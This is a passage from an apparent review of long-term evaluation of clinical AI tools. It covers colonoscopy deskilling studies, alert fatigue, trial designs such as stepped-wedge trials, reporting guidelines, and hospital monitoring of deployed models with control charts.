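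A few doctors also account for much of the change. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the later unaided procedures but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop in detections. A general loss of skill would probably have affected the two groups more evenly.

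The doctors had also used the software only briefly. The analysis includes 734 aided colonoscopies, about 39 per doctor, though this excludes the early cases and any screening procedures. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to have lost a fifth of their detection ability so quickly. A change in attention on the days without the software is more plausible, and attention could recover.

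In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but argue that doctors may be reallocating skill. If software reliably marks polyps, a doctor may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. They consider this harmful only if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills that staff need when the software fails, and they recommend regular practice with the software off. However, the Polish records don't include withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel, so they provide little evidence about where the effort went. Replying to this letter and others, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

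### Longer studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their measurements in advance for *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven had previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

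| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but almost none of the gain remained after it was removed. The experienced doctors did not improve. The less experienced group's detection rate of 36.3% after removal makes it look as if they kept more than half of their gain, but this is mainly because the doctors with higher starting rates did most of the colonoscopies in that phase. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average starting rates, did only 14, 17 and 25. If each doctor had kept their own starting rate, the group's rate in the last phase would still have been 35.8%. The same calculation for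 the middle phase, when they had the software, gives 32.5%, well below the 39.5% they achieved. Pedersen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors and patients (odds ratio 1.03 for the last phase against the first).

The Japanese study was longer, but its design makes it harder to interpret. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the endoscopy rooms had the software, so doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with the software to 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms, then used running totals to track detection by each group of doctors. Doctors whose adenoma detection rate had been 25% or higher before the software arrived improved in both kinds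 of room. Those who had started below 25% improved with the software, but their detection without it did not change.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study robust evidence that long-term use doesn't erode skill, but notes that it covered a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on the research team. A more serious problem is that every doctor had access to the software, so there was no comparison group to show whether the better doctors learned from it or would have improved anyway over three years.

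The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed despite the matching. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without the software, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial polyps. But invasive cancers are usually easy to see, so it is perhaps more likely that sicker patients went to the rooms without the software. If so, the unaided detection rates partly reflect differences in the patients and are a less reliable measure of doctors' skill.

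### Why the studies could disagree

The Polish doctors used the software on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely by the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill is temporary and fades once doctors stop using the software. But doctors in the Japanese study also alternated between working with and without it, and their unaided detection did not fall.

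The studies also used different measures, as the ADR includes adenomas of any size and the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. Since the number of advanced adenomas didn't fall in Poland, the adenomas no longer being found there were probably mostly small, and the Norwegian trial could not have detected a similar loss.

Changes over time could have biased the results in opposite directions. The Polish comparison covers one winter in which the screening programme stopped, so a change in the mix of patients may have looked like a loss of skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors were, on average, 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time itself, but their trial was too small to rule out a modest one.

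The Norwegian and Polish results are both consistent with a true fall of three or four percentage points. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting value of 28.3%, this corresponds to anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The Polish interval runs from a fall of 1.6 points to one of 10.5. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill in experienced endoscopists is weak, but the evidence against a small or temporary loss is not much stronger.

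None of the three studies followed doctors at centres without the software over the same period. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) made such a comparison in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, choosing US Veterans Health Administration facilities at random to receive the software first. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 of these facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 others that were still waiting. But they did not measure unaided detection at the facilities that had the software, and they describe its effect on skill as undetermined. A study with both a control group like theirs and days without the software, as at the Polish centres, would come much closer to an answer.

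### Training with the software from the start

Doctors who learn colonoscopy with the software might never develop the skill to do it unaided. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained endoscopists in Kraków, three who had trained with the software and three who had trained without it. The study examined each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training.

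The doctors who had trained with the software had a higher unaided adenoma detection rate (35.5% compared with 30.3%). They found sessile polyps, which are flat and easy to miss, in 12.5% of patients compared with 7.1%, and spent a median of nine minutes inspecting the bowel compared with eight. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to look more carefully. This explanation is tentative because inspection times were missing for 38% of procedures.

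The result is less certain than the 6,000 patients suggest, because the study compared only two groups of three doctors. It was also retrospective, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to train with the software. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a range of 14% to 36% for trainees' adenoma detection rates. With that much variation, two groups of three could easily differ by five points even if they had trained in the same way. The result is some evidence that such training doesn't leave doctors helpless without the software, but poor evidence that it makes them better.

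### Over-reliance in other specialties

Over-reliance is related to loss of skill but occurs while clinicians are using the tool. It happens when a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion or overlooks something because the tool did not mark it. Researchers can measure it by including cases in which the tool is wrong and comparing clinicians' accuracy on them with and without its output.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review whose search covered doctors in any specialty, describes reading experiments, including one with mammograms, in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong or when it missed a cancer. Warning doctors may not be enough, since the review also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had trained in the strengths and limits of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they merely expected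 the software's support.

Doctors can also rely on a tool too little. In a randomised trial with written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Like the Penda clinicians, who only partly followed most of the red-alert advice, these doctors gained little from the good advice available to them.

These experiments measure how clinicians respond to a tool at one point in time, so they don't show whether reliance grows over months of use. There is even less evidence of lost skill outside colonoscopy. Of the nine main studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* appraises, only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided performance after a period with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite the weakening of pilots' manual flying skills through heavy use of automation as a reason to expect similar effects in medicine.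 The comparison has some merit for procedures that doctors now rarely do by hand, but endoscopists still steer the instrument and examine the bowel themselves when the software is on.

### Alerts late in the day

By one estimate, polyp-detection software produces 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them boxes that appear briefly around a fold or some bowel content. At that rate, a doctor who does seven colonoscopies in a day sees more than 180 false alarms.

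Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at the University of Montreal Hospital Center by their place in the doctor's day. In the first three procedures, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9% with the software and 39.4% without it. In the fourth to seventh, it was 39.9% with the software and 40.9% without it.

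Huang and colleagues suggest that repeated alerts wear doctors down. General tiredness is a less likely explanation, because it should have lowered the unaided detection rate too. But they inferred the fatigue from detection rates and did not record whether doctors ignored correct alerts. The results could also reflect differences between doctors with long and short lists, or between patients seen earlier and later in the day.

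Two other studies found the opposite. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a cohort study that drew on a clinical trial, compared colonoscopies early and late in each half-day session. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a quasi-randomised trial, compared the hours before and after noon. The table shows how many percentage points the software added to the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in each period.

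| Study | Gain early | Gain late |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10.5 | −1.0 |
| *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* | 11.0 | 15.6 |

In the cohort study, the gain from the software grew because unaided detection fell from 13.7% early in the session to 5.7% late, while aided detection stayed at about 22%. A tired doctor misses more polyps, which gives the software more to catch, but may also pay less attention to its alerts. Which effect is larger could depend on the length of the list, the number of false alarms and how much doctors miss unaided. In Montreal, the unaided rate was high and steady all day, so the software did not have more missed polyps to catch as the day went on.

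Clinicians do not always become less responsive to alerts over weeks or months. At Penda Health, they left fewer red alerts unresolved as the 2025 study went on, but this took sustained effort from managers, and the study ended after 11 weeks. Clinicians may find it harder to keep paying attention to hospital alerts, particularly where the number of alerts grows each year, as it did with the sepsis model at the German community hospital.

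### When clinicians stop using the tool

An accurate AI tool can't help patients if clinicians don't use it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in Nature Medicine, of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several LLMs. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

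Each additional hour on duty also lowered the odds that a doctor opened the system by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.83). A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

These two declines may have different causes. Yesil attributes the fall within shifts to fatigue, but a crowded department or a growing list of unfinished tasks could also leave doctors with less time to open the system. Fatigue alone would not reduce use from week to week, because doctors rest between shifts. Over those weeks, the novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided the system was not worth the time. They still used it selectively, and the odds that they opened it were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology.

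The fall in use also makes the trial's result on length of stay hard to interpret. If the system shortened visits only when doctors opened it, and by the end they opened it less than a third of the time, most of the effect would disappear from the average. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a pilot in which 28 senior hospital doctors had an LLM in the patient record for a month. Of these, 18 used it daily and five gave it up after first trying it.

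Orzeszko and colleagues cite a colonoscopy centre where doctors could choose whether to turn on polyp-detection software. They did so in 52.1% of procedures, and the centre's adenoma detection rate (ADR) did not improve. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons for such choices, based on interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used this kind of software. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert and did not find the alerts tiring. Mid-career doctors learned to ignore the false ones. Most late-career doctors stopped using the software because the alerts distracted them and rarely pointed to a polyp that mattered. Several tried it again every few months and were still dissatisfied. With so few people, the differences between career stages are only suggestive.

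The late-career doctors would lose something by stopping only if the software helps experienced doctors. It did not help them in the Norwegian trial, but that trial had only six such doctors. Dominitz and colleagues had 269 endoscopists at the facilities with the software, and found that its effect did not depend on how good a doctor's detection had been beforehand. Given this larger sample, an expert who turns the software off may detect fewer polyps, although many of the extra polyps found with it are small and may never have become cancer.

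## Designing a study that follows a tool over time

To find out whether a tool still helps in its third year, researchers need to compare patients treated with it to similar patients treated without it, and keep that comparison fair for all three years. Few studies of clinical AI attempt this. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 20 emergency department studies, eight evaluated a tool prospectively or in live care and only two assessed one after implementation.

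### Comparing a hospital with its own past

A before-and-after study compares patients' outcomes in the months before a tool was introduced with those in the months after. It costs little because the hospital already has the records, but it cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed over the same period.

Suppose a hospital measures its rate of patient deterioration every six months. The rate is 11.0%, 10.5% and 10.0% in the three half-years before it installs an alert, and 9.5%, 9.0% and 8.5% in the three after. A before-and-after comparison shows the average falling from 10.5% to 9.0%. But the rate was already dropping by half a percentage point every six months and kept dropping at the same pace, so there is no sign that the alert had an effect.

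An interrupted time series accounts for this by estimating the trend before the tool was introduced, extending it forward and comparing later results with it. In the example, the two match. Analysts can also adjust for seasonal variation if they have several years of earlier data. The design can't separate the tool's effect from that of another change made at about the same time, such as a new rapid-response team.

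Forecasts also become less reliable over a long follow-up. In the example, extending the trend for ten years would bring the deterioration rate to zero. Definitions may change too. Fosset and colleagues point out that international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and a series that ran through that year could jump without any change in the patients. Comparison with a similar hospital without the tool would reveal some of these problems, if such a hospital exists and will share its data.

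### Randomising wards or hospitals

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool and switches to it on a date chosen at random. Analysts compare each ward with its earlier results and with wards still waiting for the tool in the same months, so a bad winter affects both groups. Fosset and colleagues favour the design for AI tools partly because every site eventually gets the tool. They cite a trial in which predictions of death, combined with prompts to doctors, led to more conversations with cancer patients about the goals of their care.

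More wards have the tool in later months than in earlier ones, so the analysis must account for the effect of time. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed* warns that seasonal variation in the outcome can otherwise bias the result. The greater difficulty for long follow-up is that the comparison group shrinks at each step until no ward is left without the tool.

In a parallel cluster-randomised trial, researchers give the tool to some wards or hospitals from the start and withhold it from the others until the end, so there is still a comparison group in the third year. However, many sites go without the tool for years, and some may buy a similar one rather than wait. With only a dozen wards, one group can also end up with sicker patients by chance.

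Staff movement and turnover complicate both designs. Nurses who work on several wards may bring habits they learned from the alerts to wards without alerts, which makes the tool look less effective than it is. When trained nurses leave, their replacements may respond to alerts less well. The trial should measure this real decline, but it will miss it if the research team keeps retraining staff in a way that no ordinary hospital would.

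### Randomising patients, and keeping a registry

Randomising individual patients gives the fairest comparison at the outset, because thousands of patients form more evenly matched groups than a dozen wards do. The design suits a tool that acts once per patient, such as software that reads a screening scan. Recruiting the patients is expensive, but researchers can then follow both groups for years at modest cost through national death and cancer registers.

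Patients may move away or withdraw over a long follow-up. Patients in the comparison group may also receive the tool at their next visit, which reduces any difference between the groups. The same clinicians often treat both groups, so any skill they gain or lose by using the tool also affects the comparison group, as can happen in colonoscopy. This design suits ward alerts poorly, because a nurse who has just answered an alert for one patient may watch the patient in the next bed more closely.

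A registry records every patient on whom clinicians use a tool, often at many hospitals and for many years. It can pick up rare harms that a trial would be too small to find. On its own it gives weak evidence about benefit, because clinicians choose when to use the tool and hospitals choose whether to take part. Its quality also depends on upkeep, which means paying for data entry long after the first results. Registries are most useful for following patients whom researchers have already randomised.

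### A worked example: an alert on 12 wards

A hospital wants to test a deterioration alert on 12 acute wards over 18 months. Each ward admits 300 patients a quarter. The research team randomly assigns the wards to four groups of three, each with one surgical and two medical wards. The table gives the number of quarters each group has had the alert, including the current one.

| Wards | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 | Months 16–18 |
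|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the first six months, the model runs silently on all 12 wards and no ward has the alert. The team could have switched on Group A's alert three months earlier and observed all the wards for an extra three months at the end. However, *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2026) found that measurements before the first switch usually help far more than measurements after the last one. In one calculation, adding a single period at the start raised the chance of detecting an effect from 70% to about 78%, because it showed more clearly how the clusters differed at the start.

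**Outcome.** The main outcome is death, or organ support in intensive care, within 30 days of admission. About 10% of patients have this outcome. The team does not count transfers to intensive care as outcomes, because a good alert might increase them by getting sick patients there sooner. Each patient counts towards the ward that first admitted them, even if they later move.

The team calculates the outcome every quarter. It also records each month how many alerts staff answer within 30 minutes, so that it can tell whether a fading benefit comes from the nurses or the model. It repeats the measurements at months 24 and 30. No wards are still waiting for the tool by then, so the team could detect a marked worsening but not identify its cause.

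**Model updates.** The plan allows recalibration and small threshold changes only at the start of a quarter, and they must apply to every ward that has the alert. New inputs or a new type of model would need another trial. The team can switch the alert off at any time if it seems to be harming patients, but the main analysis still counts wards where it is off as having it.

In Fosset and colleagues' invented sepsis example, a recalibrated model runs in silent mode for seven days before it goes back into use. These 12 wards have about 280 admissions a week and 28 patients with the outcome, some of whom the team would not identify until a month later. Seven days could therefore reveal technical faults but would hardly test calibration. The team also runs each new version on stored data from earlier quarters.

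An update also changes which effect the trial estimates. The main analysis estimates the effect of the alert as the hospital maintains it, including any updates. Fosset and colleagues describe a method, the parametric g-formula, that could estimate what would have happened if the first version had stayed in place. It models how patients' condition and outcomes develop over time and simulates them without the update, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of that model.

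**Subgroups.** The team names a few subgroups in advance, such as patients aged 70 or over, and tests whether the alert's effect differs between each subgroup and the other patients. If the two groups are equally large, the margin of error on that difference is about twice the margin on the overall effect. The trial will therefore detect only large differences, and a worrying result for older patients would be a reason to investigate further.

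Some patients die after going home, so the team links its records to the national death register. It fills remaining gaps with estimates based on similar patients, then checks how much the result depends on those estimates. Suppose 4% of patients on alert wards have no recorded outcome, and the outcome occurs in 10% of the others. If it occurs in 30% of the missing patients, the rate for all patients on these wards is 10.8%, and leaving out the missing patients would understate the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

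This trial has new patients each quarter. Missing data would matter more in a trial that measured the same patients repeatedly, such as a trial of a diabetes tool, because the sickest patients might be the most likely to drop out. *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout* addresses this by modelling the outcome and the dropout together.

### Why a single average can mislead

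The usual analysis of a stepped-wedge trial assumes that the tool works immediately and stays equally effective. It models each ward's rate in each quarter as a baseline for the ward plus an adjustment for the quarter, plus one fixed effect if the ward has the alert. Three different histories of the alert's effect show what can go wrong. In each, the alert lowers the outcome rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points over a ward's first year.

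| Effect of the alert | 1st quarter of use | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | True average | Estimate that assumes a fixed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fades | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.25 |
| Builds | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1.5 | +0.25 |

Even the true average does not show how the benefit changed over time. A hospital would switch the alert off if the benefit had disappeared by the fourth quarter and keep it if the benefit were still growing.

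The usual fixed-effect estimate is worse because it exaggerates a benefit that fades and makes a benefit that grows look like slight harm. Once Group A has the alert, the analysis includes Group A in the comparison for the groups that switch later. If Group A is still improving, the analysis wrongly treats the improvement as a hospital-wide trend and subtracts it from the alert's effect. In this design, the estimate equals 0.90 times the effect in the first quarter of use, plus 0.30 times the second, minus 0.05 times the third and minus 0.15 times the fourth.

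The same problem occurs in real trials. Kenny and colleagues describe a reanalysis of an Australian trial that withdrew weekend health services from 12 hospital wards. The effect grew substantially from the third period after withdrawal.

The remedy is to let the effect depend on how long a ward has had the alert. If s is the ward's quarter of use, the fixed effect becomes:

effect = θ + λ × (s − 1)

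Here θ is the effect in the first quarter of use and λ is the change with each further quarter. In the fading history, θ is −3 and λ is +1. To test for fading, the team checks whether λ differs from zero, which is a test of the interaction between having the alert and time since its introduction. A straight line would not show a benefit that rose and then fell, so the team also estimates each quarter's effect separately and plots the four results.

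This flexibility reduces precision. These 12 wards would need about twice as many patients to estimate the average effect as precisely as under the fixed-effect assumption, and Kenny and colleagues report that the increase is commonly between 1.5 and 3 times. The loss of precision is greatest for late effects, because all four groups contribute to the estimate for the first quarter of use and only Group A contributes to the fourth. If each ward's rate varies only by chance, the margin of error is about ±1.6 points for the first quarter and ±3.7 for the fourth. The study would have at most a 60% chance of detecting a fade of one point per quarter.

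Kenny and colleagues suggest considering a parallel trial when the long-term effect matters most. If the hospital turned the alert on in six wards at month 7 and kept the other six waiting until month 18, the margin would be about ±2.4 points in every quarter of use. Compared with the stepped design, the estimate would be less precise for the first quarter and more precise for the fourth. Wards would go without the alert for 48 ward-quarters instead of 42, which is a small increase, though staff on the six waiting wards might disagree.

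The effect may also change with the calendar date, regardless of how long each ward has had the alert. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) includes the examples of an outbreak and a steady improvement in ordinary care. For an AI tool, alert fatigue should depend on how long each ward has had the alert, while a software update or a faulty laboratory feed affects every ward on the same day. Lee and colleagues show that an analysis built for one kind of change can get the direction of the average effect wrong when the other kind is present. They did not study both kinds occurring together, which is probably the usual situation in a hospital. The log of updates helps show whether the effect changed when the software did.

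### The case for short evaluation

A trial often takes several years from design to publication, and by then the tested version of the tool may no longer exist. Even in the short Penda trial, newer models had overtaken the tested LLM by the time the results appeared. A vendor that releases two versions a year could not run an 18-month trial of each.

Waiting also harms patients if the tool works. Suppose the alert on the 12 wards lowers the outcome rate by a steady 3.5 percentage points. The hospital admits 12,600 patients during the 42 ward-quarters without it, and it would have kept about 440 of them from dying or needing organ support. A hospital that ran a six-month trial and then turned the alert on in every ward would prevent most of these outcomes.

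The argument is strongest for LLMs, whose vendors may replace them within months, and weaker for risk models, which hospitals often run unchanged for years. It is also weaker for effects on staff, because whether nurses still answer alerts after a year probably depends more on how many alerts they get and how often these are right than on the exact model version. The 440 patients are a reason not to wait only if the alert works, which the hospital doesn't know when it begins.

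Researchers have proposed several ways to keep long-term evidence useful as versions change. One is a bridging study, which runs the old and new versions on the same patients, usually in silent mode. Suppose each version flags 2,000 of 10,000 admissions, with 1,900 in common. If the old version's alerts prevented 350 bad outcomes, spread evenly over the flagged patients, the new version would prevent only about 18 fewer, or 5%, even if its alerts for the 100 newly flagged patients prevented nothing. The trial of the old version would still be a good guide to the new one. This reasoning fails if the update changes how staff see or respond to the alert, and it is hard to apply to an LLM that words its advice differently each time.

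Fosset and colleagues recommend adaptive platform trials, which keep running under a single protocol. Researchers add each new version as another group, retire old versions and check for harm at preset intervals. This keeps the trial current, but it needs enough patients for every version and a continuing group without the tool, which raises the same ethical objection as a holdout set. Analysts must also compare each version with patients treated in the same months, or improvements in ordinary care will make the newest version look better than it is. Fosset and colleagues acknowledge that many regulatory frameworks only partly accommodate such trials.

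Researchers can also run one long trial to test whether an early measure predicts a later outcome and, if it does, judge new versions of the tool on the early measure alone. On the 12 wards, the early measure might be the time from an alert to treatment. If the trial shows that faster treatment prevents deaths, researchers could assess a later version within weeks by checking that its alerts are as accurate and that staff act on them as fast. But the link may not survive a large change in the tool. In colonoscopy, for example, a link that held for doctors' own detection rates may not hold for the extra tiny polyps that software finds.

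All of these methods still require a long trial at the start. A bridging study needs an earlier trial to connect to, and an early measure needs a long trial to validate it. But these methods make it reasonable to run one long trial of a type of tool and much shorter studies of its successors.

### What the reporting guidelines require

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should state when they publish a study. They don't prescribe how to run the study, so a report can follow the guidelines and still describe a trial that was too short.

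DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*) covers small, early studies in live care. It defines a version as a unique reference for the state of a system at one point in time. One checklist item covers learning curves, meaning how users' performance changes with experience, and researchers who did not study them should say so and explain why. The expert group disagreed about changing a system during a study. They saw value in early changes if researchers work safely and report them, but considered changes during a comparative trial questionable unless the protocol allows for them. They left out users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it, but noted that trust changes with experience and should influence when a trial starts collecting data.

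CONSORT-AI is a reporting guideline for randomised trials of AI interventions. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues ask researchers to state which version they used, whether earlier studies tested the same one, and whether it changed during the trial and why. The guideline builds on the general CONSORT checklist, which includes the dates of recruitment and follow-up. Liu and colleagues left out systems that keep learning from new data because there were no tangible examples in healthcare in 2020.

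*TRIPOD+AI statement* is a reporting guideline for studies that develop or test prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to report the dates of data collection, the end of follow-up, the time horizon of the prediction and the treatments that patients received. They also ask for a description of any update to the model and its performance afterwards. The guideline does not require yearly accuracy figures, so a single AUROC for a five-year period would meet it even if the model had declined throughout.

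Researchers often don't report which version of an algorithm they tested. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI. The median trial met 90% of the checklist, but only 20% of trials reported the algorithm's version. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one researchers tested, and nobody can do a bridging study between the two.

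## Monitoring a tool in daily use

A hospital that keeps using an AI tool after a trial ends has to find out for itself when the tool stops working. Monitoring means regularly measuring how the tool behaves so that staff can repair it, retrain it or switch it off in time. These measurements can show that the tool's behaviour has changed, but not whether patients do better with the tool unless there is a comparison group.

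### A working plan

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care, an academic medical centre in California, uses to monitor both prediction models and LLM tools. The framework covers system integrity (whether the software keeps running without errors while the computer systems around it change), performance (whether the output stays accurate as medical practice changes) and impact (whether clinicians and patients still benefit). Each tool's monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review the measurements, who must act if they change and what that person should do.

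For example, a hypothetical hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, and its deterioration model sends 200 alerts, of which 35% are correct.

| Part | Measure | Review | Responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of predictions made without a recent blood result (normally 5%) | Daily | IT lead | Above 15%: trace the fault, and suspend the alerts if it lasts more than a day |
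| Performance | Positive predictive value (PPV) and calibration | Monthly | Data scientist | If a chart raises an alarm: review recent alerts, then repair the data, recalibrate or retrain |
| Impact | Share of alerts that nurses answer within 30 minutes (normally 75%) | Quarterly | Senior nurse | Below 60%: ask the wards why, then change the threshold or retire the tool |

The three roles follow a pattern that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes at some organisations, where each model has a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The last column matters as much as the measures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found monitoring more useful when hospitals tied it to corrective steps and clear ownership. Without these, staff may watch a figure fall for months, each assuming that someone else will deal with it.

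How often a tool needs checking depends on the harm a fault could do. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* wanted much more frequent checks on software for stroke than on less critical tools. They also wanted a fresh check after any change in hardware or software, which takes little effort and would have caught the mammography update that tripled recalls.

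Impact is the hardest part to measure. The nurses' response rate shows whether they still act on alerts, but not whether acting on them helps. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that departments may define success differently. A finance director might count shorter stays while the nurses count interruptions, so the plan has to specify in advance which measure would justify retiring the tool.

Vanderbilt University has built its own monitoring system, VAMOS, with a page for each model and summaries that different kinds of staff can expand. The university's *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) notes as a practical difficulty that the people who must respond to a failing model work in teams spread across the health system.

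### Signals that need no outcomes

A hospital can detect some faults on the day they happen, before it knows patients' outcomes. It can count the predictions that lack a blood result, time how long results take to arrive and track the number of alerts. In Kopanitsa's four systems, months with more missing inputs had lower calibration slopes, so counting missing inputs can give an early warning.

The alert count also has a normal range. If each of 1,000 patients a month has a 20% chance of triggering an alert, the monthly total has a standard deviation of about 13 and will almost always fall between 162 and 238. A jump to 300 after a change to a nursing form would be obvious, but a slow rise is easier to miss. The share of patients that the sepsis model flagged at the German community hospital rose by only about 0.15 percentage points a month. Staff would probably not have noticed this by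 comparing each month with the one before, so they should compare each month with a fixed baseline.

AI tools that read medical images need different monitoring signals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several, including those used by CheXstray, a system that compares recent chest X-rays with a reference set. CheXstray combines the technical data stored with each image, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed numerical description of the image into a single measure of drift.

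Monitoring a tool's inputs and number of alerts can miss a real problem or flag a harmless change. If a new treatment halves the risk among alerted patients, the inputs and the number of alerts stay the same, but half the alerts that would have been correct are now false. In a large hospital, a 0.3-year rise in average patient age between two groups of 50,000 is statistically significant, but it would not make any sensible risk model noticeably less accurate.

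### Signals that depend on outcomes

PPV, sensitivity, AUROC and calibration cannot be calculated until outcomes are known, a delay called label lag. A hospital can check a 24-hour deterioration prediction the next day, but it must wait 30 days to check a prediction of 30-day mortality. If a laboratory replaces an analyser on 1 March and the model starts making mistakes, the hospital will not know the outcomes of the last March patients until 30 April. The complete March figures are therefore not available until early May, by which time the model has sent about 400 more alerts. For a tool that reads screening mammograms, the wait for interval cancers is two or three years.

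Hospitals can shorten the wait for outcomes by using a surrogate label, a measure that is available sooner and stands in for the outcome. Dolin and colleagues' examples are 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission, laboratory results and billing codes. But surrogates can drift too, as billing codes may have done for the German sepsis and delirium models.

Measuring sensitivity also requires more outcome data than measuring PPV, because it needs outcomes for every patient, not only those who triggered an alert. Collecting them is a lot of work if a clinician has to read each record to decide whether the patient had sepsis.

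### A control chart, and what it misses

Monthly figures vary by chance even when nothing has changed. A control chart plots the figure each month and raises an alarm only when it falls outside limits that chance would rarely cross. For the invented hospital, with 200 alerts a month and a baseline PPV of 35%, the standard deviation is:

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The limits on a chart are usually three standard deviations from the baseline, so the lower limit is 35 − 10.1, or about 25%. If the model stays the same, the PPV will fall below that line less than once in 60 years.

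If the true PPV drops to 30%, the monthly figures vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the limit is about 1.6 standard deviations below that. By the usual bell-curve approximation, a month has a 5.7% chance of falling below the limit, or about one in 17, so the hospital would wait almost a year and a half on average for the alarm. A fall to 20% would trigger the alarm in about 95% of months, so the chart detects a sudden collapse much sooner than a modest decline.

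A tighter limit would help somewhat. At two standard deviations, the limit is 28%, and a model with a PPV of 30% would fall below it in about three months out of ten. But an unchanged model would also fall below it about once every four years. The hospital could instead plot quarterly figures, each based on 600 alerts, and keep the limit at three standard deviations. The average wait to detect a PPV of 30% would then be about nine months.

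### Adding up small shortfalls

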